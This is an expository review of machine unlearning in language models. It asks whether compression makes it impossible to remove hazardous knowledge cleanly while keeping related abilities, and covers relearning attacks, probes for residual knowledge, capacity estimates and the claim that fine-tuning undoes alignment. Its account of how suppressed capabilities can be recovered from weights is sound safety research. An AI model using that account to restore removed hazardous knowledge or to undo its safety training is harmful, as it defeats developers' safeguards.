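# Compression limits on removing specific knowledge from trained neural networks

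## What it means to remove knowledge from a network

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, while keeping its other abilities. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, traces the early research to European privacy law, which gives people a right to request deletion of their data. Deleting a row from a database does not change a model that has already trained on that row. Interest has since spread to removing copyrighted text, outdated facts and dangerous knowledge.

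Suppose a company trains a language model on most of the public text it can collect, including research on infectious disease. Some of what the model learns would help a malicious user make a pathogen more dangerous. Much more of it helps doctors, students and vaccine researchers, and both rest on the same cell biology. The company wants to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. Training stores knowledge by adjusting a fixed set of numbers, the weights, and each weight takes part in answers on many subjects, so the company cannot delete the dangerous part as it would a file. The weights also take up far less room than the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 7 terabytes. Such a network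 has to compress the text, so it keeps regularities that serve many passages and holds few passages word for word. Does this compression limit, in principle, the removal of one piece of knowledge while the rest stays, or have the methods so far just been poor?

In unlearning research, the forget set, F, is the data or knowledge to remove, and the retain set, R, is what should stay. The retain cost of a removal is the wanted ability that it destroys. Knowledge editing is a narrower operation that changes weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. For example, if an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should give that location however the question is phrased, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same. Editing replaces the old fact, whereas unlearning aims to remove it without a replacement. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning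 for Large Language Models*, accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remnants of the old association.

### Four standards of success

The weakest standard concerns only the model's output. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives a formal version, in which the probability that a response reveals a listed piece of knowledge must stay below a small tolerance ε for every query, while general capability stays about the same. A model can meet this standard by refusing to answer, or a developer can add a filter. This is suppression, because the model stops revealing the knowledge but it can still be recoverable from the weights. Most approximate methods achieve only suppression, according to *Suppression or Deletion* (2026). Evaluators also can't confirm that the standard holds for every query,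 since they can try only a finite list of prompts.

Researchers widely use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, to test whether a model can still answer questions on hazardous subjects. Its multiple-choice questions cover proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber hazards. An unlearning method does well if accuracy on these questions falls toward guessing while accuracy on ordinary subjects holds. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that this score measures suppression of a capability, because no particular set of training documents defines the target and no retrained model serves as the comparison. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that some WMDP questions test skills and others draw on the same pieces of information, so they filtered the questions before using them to look for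 hidden facts.

A second standard is resistance to relearning, which is further training that brings removed knowledge back. A model meets the standard if its accuracy on F stays low however an attacker trains it within a fixed budget of examples or training steps. The budget has to be limited because any network that can still learn can learn F afresh from enough material about F. Deeb and Roger object that if knowledge returns after a few hundred steps, an evaluator cannot tell from the count alone whether the knowledge was hidden in the weights or the attacker taught it again. Some defences also raise the count by slowing down fine-tuning, without removing anything.

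Deeb and Roger's remedy is to split the forget set into two groups of facts, T and V, such that nobody could guess V from T. The attacker retrains the model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. Facts in V that come back cannot have come from the retraining data, so the weights must have held them. (With the methods they tried, most of the lost accuracy did come back.)

The third standard has no budget and applies to the weights themselves. Let Y be the answer to a question, treated as a random quantity, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger require that I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. They give the example of the World Health Organization, which was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

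The condition applies only to facts that nobody could guess, because a model trained on some general history can still rule out the Middle Ages as the organisation's founding date after the removal. Hazardous knowledge nearly always has roots in ordinary science, so the condition for removing it should be that the weights carry no information about the answer beyond what the retained data provides, or I(U(θ); Y | R) = 0.

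Researchers can only estimate quantities like this for a large network. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares a model's internal activations before and after unlearning, looking for information about whether a given text belonged to the forget set. Information found only in the original model counts as unlearned knowledge, and information found in both models counts as residual knowledge. On two standard benchmarks, a linear classifier applied to the activations could still identify forget-set texts after every major unlearning algorithm tested, even where the model's outputs suggested that unlearning had worked.

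Success with such a probe is much better evidence that knowledge remains than failure is that it has been removed. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail on some unlearned models from which a cleverly worded prompt can still extract the knowledge. Detecting that an example was in the training set also differs from recovering the answer to a question, so the finding bears more directly on privacy than on hazardous knowledge.

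Retrain-equivalence is the strictest standard: an unlearned model must match one trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. Write A(R) for the random result of training on R, and U for the random result of unlearning. The usual approximate definition, which borrows its form from differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible models that

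Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ, and Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. An exactly retrain-equivalent model also meets the third standard, because training on R alone cannot put anything about F into the weights that R does not supply. However, a model can meet the third standard without being retrain-equivalent. For example, setting every weight to zero removes all information, but retraining on R would not produce such a network. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter scale of behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting, and also reserves the highest level for retrain-equivalence.

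This ordering has an exception, because a retrain-equivalent model is not always silent. If the retained data also support a forbidden answer, a model that never saw F may still give that answer. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on how much a silenced model must differ from a retrained one. Let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives an answer in the forbidden set, and suppose that unlearning lowers this to α or less, with α below ρ. The two models' predictions then differ by at least ρ − α in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. With ρ at 0.30 and α at 0.01, the gap is at least 0.29. The developer must then choose between silencing the model and making it behave as if it had never seen F.

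### Removing data and removing a capability

This conflict arises from two goals that share one name. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separating them in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of training on the particular examples in F, so the reference is a model trained on everything except F. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The reference is then a model that never saw any instance of the concept, and F may be only a small sample of those instances.

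In their illustration, a classifier recognises simple shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the classifier still recognises circles, because the remaining data contain several others, but it no longer recognises the star, because the remaining data contain few like it. After perfect unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

How much the goals of untraining and unlearning differ depends on memorisation. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a model gets it right after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, since nothing else in the data would lead a model to that label. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score close to zero. If a forget set is full of ordinary examples, untraining requires almost no change to the model, while unlearning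 requires a large one. Much of the text in a hazardous field probably has low scores too, because reviews and textbooks repeat the findings of the original papers. A model that had never seen those papers might be about as capable as one that had.

Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but apply the disputed term to the opposite side. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset, and would call the other goals suppression, editing, refusal or alignment. The older, broader usage covers both goals and does little harm as long as researchers who claim success specify their reference model.

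Yoon and colleagues use the term narrowly because capability targets depend on policy. Making a model forget how to make bombs could mean removing only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and the training data does not determine which. Liu raises the same problem for plain facts, since a request to unlearn Joe Biden may or may not include the colour of his cat.

Deleting data from a model can also require more than stopping the model from answering questions about it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without authorisation, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's system. The model could later refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics because of the training. Retrain-equivalence would require removing this improvement too, to the extent that a model trained without the dataset lacks it.

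Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing hazardous knowledge is harder than privacy deletion because the target is a capability rather than identifiable data points. A capability can arise from a combination of many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, and a model may rebuild it from the pieces it keeps. For very general capabilities, even the reference model becomes unclear. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that there may be no natural subset of the training data to leave out for an ability such as detecting edges in images.

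### Three ways in which removal could fail

The claim that clean removal is impossible can mean three different things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

A suitable network may not exist if every setting of the weights that preserves R also preserves F. For example, a model that can multiply any two numbers, and knows two particular numbers, can work out their product. A developer could block that one multiplication, but a user could get around the block by doubling one of the numbers and halving the result. When F can be worked out from R in this way, no better method would help, and the developer would have to give up part of R. Training one network that has R and lacks F would refute the claim that no such network exists.

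A suitable network may exist even if no efficient method can produce it from the trained weights. When F is a set of training data, retraining on R always works, but for a large model it takes about as much compute as the original training, which unlearning is meant to avoid. A faster method may lack necessary information. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that two different datasets can produce the same trained model and yet require very different models after the same deletion, so no procedure that uses only the model and F can be right for both.

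The computation needed to remove data also depends on how the developer set up training. Liu describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the training data into N parts and trains a separate model on each. Deleting data then requires retraining only the model trained on that data, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation of full retraining. SISA does not help a developer who has already trained one large model on all the data.

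Finally, the capability may return after the developer has reached a suitable network. This can happen through later fine-tuning, documents that a user supplies in the prompt, or reasoning from knowledge the model kept. Xu and colleagues treat robustness against recovery attempts and persistence through later updates as separate kinds of evidence, and an ordinary benchmark score provides neither. If return is the problem, controlling who can retrain or query the model may matter more than improving the removal method.

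The failure of a single unlearning method, taken alone, establishes none of these limits.

### Knowledge measured in bits

Whether we can remove F from a network and keep R depends on how much of F is separate from R. Information theory has several measures of this separation.

A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, so identifying one takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, which is the PIN's entropy. For any random quantity X with a countable set of values, the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average information gained by learning its value. A binary code must give each value a whole number of bits, so the shortest average length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) explains. Encoding a long sequence of values together makes the overhead per value small.

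Code length applies the same idea to a single item under a particular model. If the model gives item x the probability q(x), the ideal code length is −log₂ q(x). A word with probability one half takes one bit, and a word with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. Better prediction gives shorter codes, which is why a language model also works as a text compressor. Morris and colleagues use code lengths to separate memorisation from general competence. They measure the code length of a passage under a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data, then count how many bits shorter the code becomes when the trained model is also available. This reduction is the amount the trained model has memorised about that passage.

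Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a string without requiring a probability distribution, which entropy needs and nobody has for the whole of virology. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines K(x) as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2^k compress by more than k bits. Conditional complexity, K(F|R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs F when given R as input, so it measures the information in F that R does not already contain.

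The number of bits that belong to a fact F alone, given everything else the model knows (R), varies widely. If F is the four-digit code, nothing in R helps to predict it, so F takes 13.3 bits with or without R. Once those bits are gone from the weights, the model cannot recover the code by reasoning and can only guess, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If F is instead the product of two 50-digit numbers that are both in R, it is about 100 digits long, or some 330 bits, but a short program can produce it by fetching the two numbers and multiplying them. Almost no bits belong to F alone, so there is almost nothing to remove. Morris and colleagues make a similar point with 2^100, whose 31 digits a model could produce by arithmetic even if it had never seen them. Hazardous knowledge presumably includes both measured values that no theory predicts and consequences of textbook principles.

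No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use upper bounds from real compressors. The complexity also varies with the choice of programming language, by up to a constant that can easily exceed 13.3 bits. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore consider a statement about the complexity of one fixed string not very meaningful. Strictly speaking, the 13.3 bits of a single code are an entropy. For a table of a million independent codes, with about 13.3 million bits, the constant hardly matters.

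The definition also sets no limit on running time. The prime factors of a very large number have almost no complexity given the number, since a short program can search for them, but the search may take longer than anyone can wait. A small K(F|R) thus means that F follows from R, but not that a particular model could work F out.

A practical substitute is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains its two-part form, in which the modeller chooses the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. A rule adds bits to the first part once and saves bits in the second part on every item it helps to predict. A rule that helps to predict a thousand items therefore shortens the total description, while an isolated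 fact is recorded as an exception. In such a description, the products would follow from a shared multiplication rule, and each bank code would need its own entry. Ordinary training does not guarantee the shortest description, so a real network may also have memorised products that it could have computed.

For a network with billions of weights, the first part of the code is awkward, because someone must choose a precision and a code for every weight. Prequential coding avoids the problem by encoding each item with a model trained on the items before it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a protocol between Alice and Bob. The two share the same untrained network, the same training procedure and a list of questions, and Alice must send Bob the answers. She encodes the first answer with the untrained network. Both then train on that answer,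 and she encodes the second with the updated network, and so on down the list. If d₁, d₂, … are the answers and qₜ is the network's prediction at step t, the total cost is

L = −Σ log₂ qₜ(dₜ | d₁, …, dₜ₋₁).

Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice, even though she never sends him any weights. The total code length is greater than the length needed to encode the answers using that final network. Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret and treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

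If the questions ask for random bank codes, each answer takes at least 13.3 bits on average to encode, however long the list. If they ask for products, the early answers take many bits, and later ones take fewer once the network has learned to multiply. Alice and Bob can also train on R first and encode only F. The total number of bits is then a measurable upper bound on K(F|R), up to a constant for the shared network and training program.

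### Superposition

Bit counts don't show where in the network F is stored. A layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and a feature, such as "this text is about a virus", often corresponds to a direction in that space. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit many more if they overlap slightly. Superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions. It works fairly well because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps rarely cause interference. Superposition is also one source of entanglement, the degree to which forget and retain knowledge share representations or weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines a very small case where features A and B point in opposite directions along a single axis. Removing the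 axis removes both features. A nonlinear output stage can suppress B's output while preserving A's, but the encoder, which the experiment leaves fixed, still represents B. Shifting one output bias back toward its old value restores B's output.

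## The argument that compression rules out clean removal

Superposition saves space inside a single layer. Some researchers make a broader argument that compression throughout the network makes clean removal impossible. On this view, a network can predict text it has never seen because training compressed the text it did see. Good compression stores a regularity once and uses it wherever it applies, so a rule of chemistry that helps with cooking, medicine and explosives becomes a single piece of machinery. Deleting that machinery to stop the model from explaining explosives also damages its answers on cooking and medicine. If developers stop the explanations without deleting the machinery, they have only blocked one of its uses. If these researchers are right, the problem will get worse as networks improve, because better networks compress more.

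The argument depends on three claims, some better supported than others: networks generalise because they compress, compression leads them to reuse structure across domains, and nobody can delete that shared structure for one domain without affecting the others.

### Does compression explain generalisation?

Under the MDL principle, a rule is justified if it shortens the total description of the data, counting the rule itself. Such a rule will usually also cover similar examples outside the training data, so a model that has shortened the description of its data probably captures something general.

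The raw size of a large network overstates its complexity, so large networks are less of a counterexample than they look. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training labels, which take about 166,000 bits to write down without a model. A network with one million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of methods that shrink trained networks, for example by rounding their weights, as a sign that the true complexity can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

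Yang and colleagues measured that complexity through the regret, the extra bits that Alice sends because her network is still learning while she transmits the answers. They prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, under a code fitted to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size and strength of regularisation. The Pearson correlation between regret and the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new images than on training images, was 0.92. The correlation was only 0.25 for an older estimate of the information that the weights carry about the training data. Another 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave similarly strong correlations for regret.

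The networks with more complex weights did generalise worse, as the compression account predicts. But all of them were image classifiers of one family, and a third factor such as regularisation could have changed both the regret and the gap. The proof also depends on a condition that nobody can check directly in a real network, and that fails when a network memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the training labels. Since a language model can hold an isolated fact only by memorising it, the theory may be weakest for the facts that unlearning aims to remove. Yang and colleagues have not tested transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and they say it is debated whether Occam's razor applies to such oversized networks at all. Shaw and colleagues concede that work on compressing networks has not yet produced a training penalty based on MDL that reliably improves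 generalisation.

*Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which ordinary training could compress what a network learns without an explicit compression objective. In Gao's model, repeated exposure strengthens a pattern while steady decay weakens everything the network has learned, so only patterns that recur often enough survive. Where patterns share weights, the decay suppresses weakly supported components and preserves the strongly supported ones that many examples share. Under some approximations, the result resembles the MDL trade-off between fitting the data and limiting the information stored. Gao's experiments covered only simple scalar memories and one nonlinear network, so the mechanism remains speculative for large models. If it does operate there, the components that last longest will also be those that the most subjects rely on.

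### Evidence that networks reuse structure

Shankar and colleagues state the common view that a model does not store facts in isolated units, so changing one can affect unrelated knowledge. The most direct evidence comes from circuits, sets of components that together account for a model's behaviour on some task. In a transformer, the components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for tasks that use language for some other purpose. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit, and the shared connections ran through all the layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, shared 17 components,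 14 of them MLP blocks. The paper raises the possibility that training pressures lead models to develop reusable routines and that the reuse helps them generalise, which is very close to what the argument from compression requires.

However, an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. When the same researchers mapped the circuits neuron by neuron, the circuits were substantially more specific to their tasks. This doesn't quite make clean removal possible, because only a small fraction of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next, so a developer would have no fixed module to remove.

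Related tasks also seem to reuse more of the same components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads that represent which task the model is doing, and found that two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads on average. Different knowledge-retrieval tasks also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks, such as translation, often used a distinct set. A developer might therefore be able to remove a language with little harm to arithmetic, but removing hazardous biology might damage the closely related biology that everyone wants to keep.

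Some skills may even need broad knowledge to form. In experiments on a synthetic task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that a network sometimes has to train on a wide range of data to learn one narrow skill, because the skill builds on simpler ones. It also found that skills are often not confined to components that a developer could prune. The researchers then explored a training penalty that pushes wanted skills into separable components while the network unlearns the rest. This approach assumes that training can change how skills are spread across components.

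Two studies have tried to measure entanglement and relate it to the results of unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how densely connected a piece of knowledge was and used the score to predict, before any unlearning, what the model would still reveal afterwards. The predictions reached an AUC of up to 0.834 on unseen cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More entanglement went with more leakage under some unlearning algorithms and less under others, so entanglement doesn't consistently protect knowledge from removal. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) measured the overlap between the directions that carry hazardous capability and those that carry general usefulness, and got about 0.19 to 0.32 on a normalised scale, depending on the model and subject. Widening the intervention from one direction to eight cut accuracy on WMDP from about 52% to 41%, and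 widening it to sixteen lowered accuracy only to about 40%. The overlap is partial, which leaves some room for selective removal but also explains why stronger forgetting starts to reduce the abilities the model should keep.

### From reuse to impossibility

The boldest version of the last step comes from *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal post by someone who co-wrote the paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The author argues that training keeps whatever is useful for prediction, and that what people call a capability results from weights that support many behaviours at once. Once the network has absorbed a capability into its compressed summary of experience, no separate part is left to remove. An unlearning method that leaves most of the summary alone can only suppress behaviour, while one that rebuilds the summary requires work proportional to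 how much structure has to change. The author suspects that no method will ever be both efficient and robust, and that the goal itself "may be incoherent".

The post bases this on an experiment with an oracle, a model that lacked the unwanted capability. The researchers trained two student models to imitate the oracle until their outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's. One student began as a copy of a model that had the capability, and the other began with random weights. When the researchers trained each student on the forbidden subject, the copy quickly recovered the capability, while the randomly initialized student learned it slowly, at roughly the same rate as the oracle.

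This is good evidence that a developer can make a model's outputs match without removing the capability from its weights, but much weaker evidence that removal is impossible. The oracle and the randomly initialised student both have the wanted behaviour without the capability, so suitable networks exist, and the remaining dispute is about how hard it is to reach one. The author more or less accepts this, and grants that a developer could damage the model enough to destroy the structure and then rebuild the wanted behaviour by distillation, which means training a fresh model on the old one's outputs. The author also allows for training methods that confine a subject to chosen weights from the start, and admits in a footnote to having no formal argument for a key assumption, that the suppressed structure must remain the easiest route back to the capability.

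Another post, *critique of machine unlearning*, reaches a similar conclusion from the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Suppose a model knows facts A and B, which together imply C, and a developer wants it to lose only C. The model would have to reason normally except when drawing conclusions from A and B. Reasoning with such an exception is not a simple function, so either a little fine-tuning will restore the inference to C or the damage will spread to reasoning in general. The post grants that rare facts with few connections to anything else can be removed.

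A single exception adds little to the description of a general rule, since naming one pair of facts among a million takes only about 20 bits. Removing a hazardous subject would require a great many exceptions, with boundaries that are hard to describe, and that could take many more bits. The preference for short descriptions therefore counts much more against removing a capability than against removing a fact. Barez and colleagues likewise expect capabilities to be spread more widely than facts through a model's parameters. They warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might also fail to recognise and avoid similar vulnerabilities in new contexts.

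### What follows from the chain rule

Kolmogorov complexity allows a more exact account of how much of F is tied up with R. Let K(R, F) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The chain rule is

K(R, F) ≈ K(R) + K(F|R),

where the error grows only with the logarithm of the lengths.

Joining a program for R to a program that produces F from R gives a program for both, with a few extra bits to mark where the first one ends. A counting argument shows that no program for both can be much shorter than the shortest pair joined this way. Suppose that some program of m bits outputs both R and F, and that programs of at most m bits output about 2^e different strings together with R. Someone who has R can list these strings and identify F by its position in the list, which takes about e bits. There are only about 2^m programs of at most m bits, so at most about 2^(m−e) strings can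 have a list as long as R's, and about m − e bits are enough to identify R. Describing R first and then F therefore takes about m bits in total, almost the same as the joint program.

The same rule holds with the roles reversed, so K(R, F) is also about K(F) + K(R|F). The information that F and R share is the saving that either one brings to a description of the other:

K(F) − K(F|R) ≈ K(R) − K(R|F).

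Suppose that K(R) = 5,000 bits, K(F) = 2,000 bits and K(F|R) = 500 bits. Separate programs for R and F would take 7,000 bits, but a joint program takes only 5,500, because 1,500 bits of F are already present in R. If F were a set of dangerous recipes, the 1,500 bits might be general chemistry, and the 500 bits particular quantities and temperatures. A developer can delete the 500 bits and keep all of R. A developer who insists on removing all 2,000 bits of F has to take 1,500 bits out of R as well, which leaves K(R|F), or 3,500 of the original 5,000. (For real strings this short, the error terms could swamp a few hundred bits, so the example is a miniature of something much larger.)

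An ideal compressor could still keep F removable, even though most of F is shared with R. It could write a 5,000-bit program that prints R, followed by a 500-bit supplement that prints F once R is available. The total is 5,500 bits, about as short as possible. Deleting the supplement removes everything that belongs to F alone and leaves R exactly as it was. The 1,500 shared bits stay, but a network trained only on R would also contain them, so even retrain-equivalence does not require removing them. Perfect compression is therefore compatible with perfectly clean removal. The exception is when K(F|R) is close to zero and nothing belongs to F alone. The problem then is that the model can work F out again from R.

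But other programs of about the same length make F much harder to remove. A compressor could begin with a 2,000-bit program for F and add a 3,500-bit supplement that prints R once F is available. Deleting the program for F would then destroy R too. A compressor could also encrypt the whole 5,500-bit program and put a short decryption routine in front of it, which would add a few bits. Cutting 500 bits out of the encrypted text would ruin the whole program, although a developer who understood the routine could decrypt the program, remove the 500-bit supplement and encrypt the rest again.

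These programs all compress about equally well, so whether removal is possible depends on how the program is arranged and whether the developer understands the arrangement, not on the amount of compression. Training by gradient descent has no particular tendency to put the part that belongs to F at the end. Read this way, the bitter-lessons post makes a plausible claim about the arrangements that training produces and how hard it is to rearrange them afterwards.

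### Real networks are not shortest programs

The chain rule describes shortest programs, which no procedure can find in general. Ordinary training can miss a short solution even when one is known to exist. Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective for transformers that, as resources grow without limit, would reward the best possible compression of any dataset. On an algorithmic task, they built a simple solution by hand and confirmed that the objective favoured it, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions.

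Imperfect compression helps a developer remove knowledge because a network with spare capacity has less need to use every piece of structure for several purposes. But the network also has room to store the same fact more than once, in which case the developer has to find every copy.

Whether a network exploits shared structure can depend on how carefully someone tunes its training. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest transformer that could memorise a set of facts about invented entities, in the style of "Paris is the capital of France". Some sets were random. Others contained symmetric relations, as when one person's sibling has that person as a sibling, or two-step relations, as when a mother's mother is a grandmother. In these structured sets, some facts follow from others, so a network that compresses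 well should be able to store them in less width. The structured sets did fit in narrower networks, but only after an extensive search over training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured sets needed networks as wide as the random ones did.

The pressure to compress also depends on how much data there is. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they run out of capacity, and only then replace memorised passages with general patterns. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, so their example model with 8 billion weights can hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes. Its 7,000 gigabytes of training text would far exceed that even if compressed tenfold. Such a model cannot rely on memorisation alone, so the argument from compression does apply to large language models in this respect.

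### How much room facts take up

If networks are so short of space, every fact might share its storage with many others. Capacity measurements let us check how much space a forget set would need.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, the five attributes come to about 47 bits per person. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, adds no bits because the employer determines it. From each trained model's accuracy, the researchers calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

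When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, though marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

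Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of tokens instead of sentences. Such sequences contain nothing to generalise, so all the bits that a trained model saves in compressing the dataset count as memorised. This amount rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The limit was 3.5 bits for models with 16-bit weights and 3.8 for models with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision raised it only slightly.

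In the most recent of these measurements, Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall of every fact and allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight at their six largest dataset sizes, which ran up to 49,920 facts. The studies used different material and split names into tokens differently, so there is no reason to expect one universal figure. For structured facts, about 2 bits per weight looks like a fair working estimate, at least for synthetic data.

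A forget set of 10,000 facts, each with 50 bits of information (about as much as one of those biographies), contains 500,000 bits. A model with 7 billion weights has a capacity of about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The forget set would fill about 0.004% of that capacity. The share would be even smaller if measured against the model's capacity for random data, which is larger.

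Even in a full network, a set of facts this small could be stored separately with almost no loss of other knowledge. The calculation doesn't show that it is, and half a million bits could instead be spread thinly over all 7 billion weights. The calculation also poses a problem for anyone who has to certify a removal, because the model could lose 99.99% of its stored information and still, in principle, have room for the entire forget set.

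The networks of Basareh and colleagues illustrate how storage can be both separate and shared. In the largest, 99% of the weights are in the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each entity or relation. The network also uses this table to produce its answers, so deleting the row for Paris would remove both the facts stored about Paris and every fact about something else to which the answer is Paris.

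### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, connect compression to a different obstacle, which is the ease with which later training undoes an earlier change. Developers usually train a language model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, a process known as alignment. Ji and colleagues model all of this as the joint compression of three datasets. D₁ is the large pretraining set, D₂ the small alignment set, and D₃ a still smaller set that stands for some later disturbance. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. For very large k and very small l, the theorem is

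dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data outweigh the alignment data by 10,000 to one, a small disturbance shifts the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. A spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and its stretch represents the change in distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. Size times change is then the same for both datasets, so when the distance changes a little for a large dataset, it changes a lot for a small one.

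Unlearning by fine-tuning also trains the network on a relatively small dataset after a huge one. If the result carries over, a little further training should undo the unlearning long before it affects anything from pretraining. That would be a reason to expect removed knowledge to return, but it would not rule out a network that has R and lacks F.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Ji and colleagues represent all text as binary strings, arranged in a tree that a larger model can learn to a greater depth. They assume that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. They call this their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also covers a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

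For the argument from compression, the theorem's most important assumption is that the datasets are independent. In the worked example, this would mean that K(F|R) equals K(F), so F and R would share no bits. The theorem therefore concerns the quantity of data, not shared structure. The mathematics also doesn't require D₂ to be alignment data. If D₁ is the retain set and D₂ is a small, unrelated forget set, then on Ji and colleagues' interpretation, further training on other material would erode F much faster than R, which is what a developer wants.

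Ji and colleagues are also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. They define the normalised rate as a constant minus the code length per symbol, so a rise in the rate should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. This does not affect the inverse relation between size and rate of change, but it means that only the experiments can support the claim that a disturbance harms the smaller dataset.

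To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across the three models and three datasets. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so the earlier copies' outputs may have been easier to predict.

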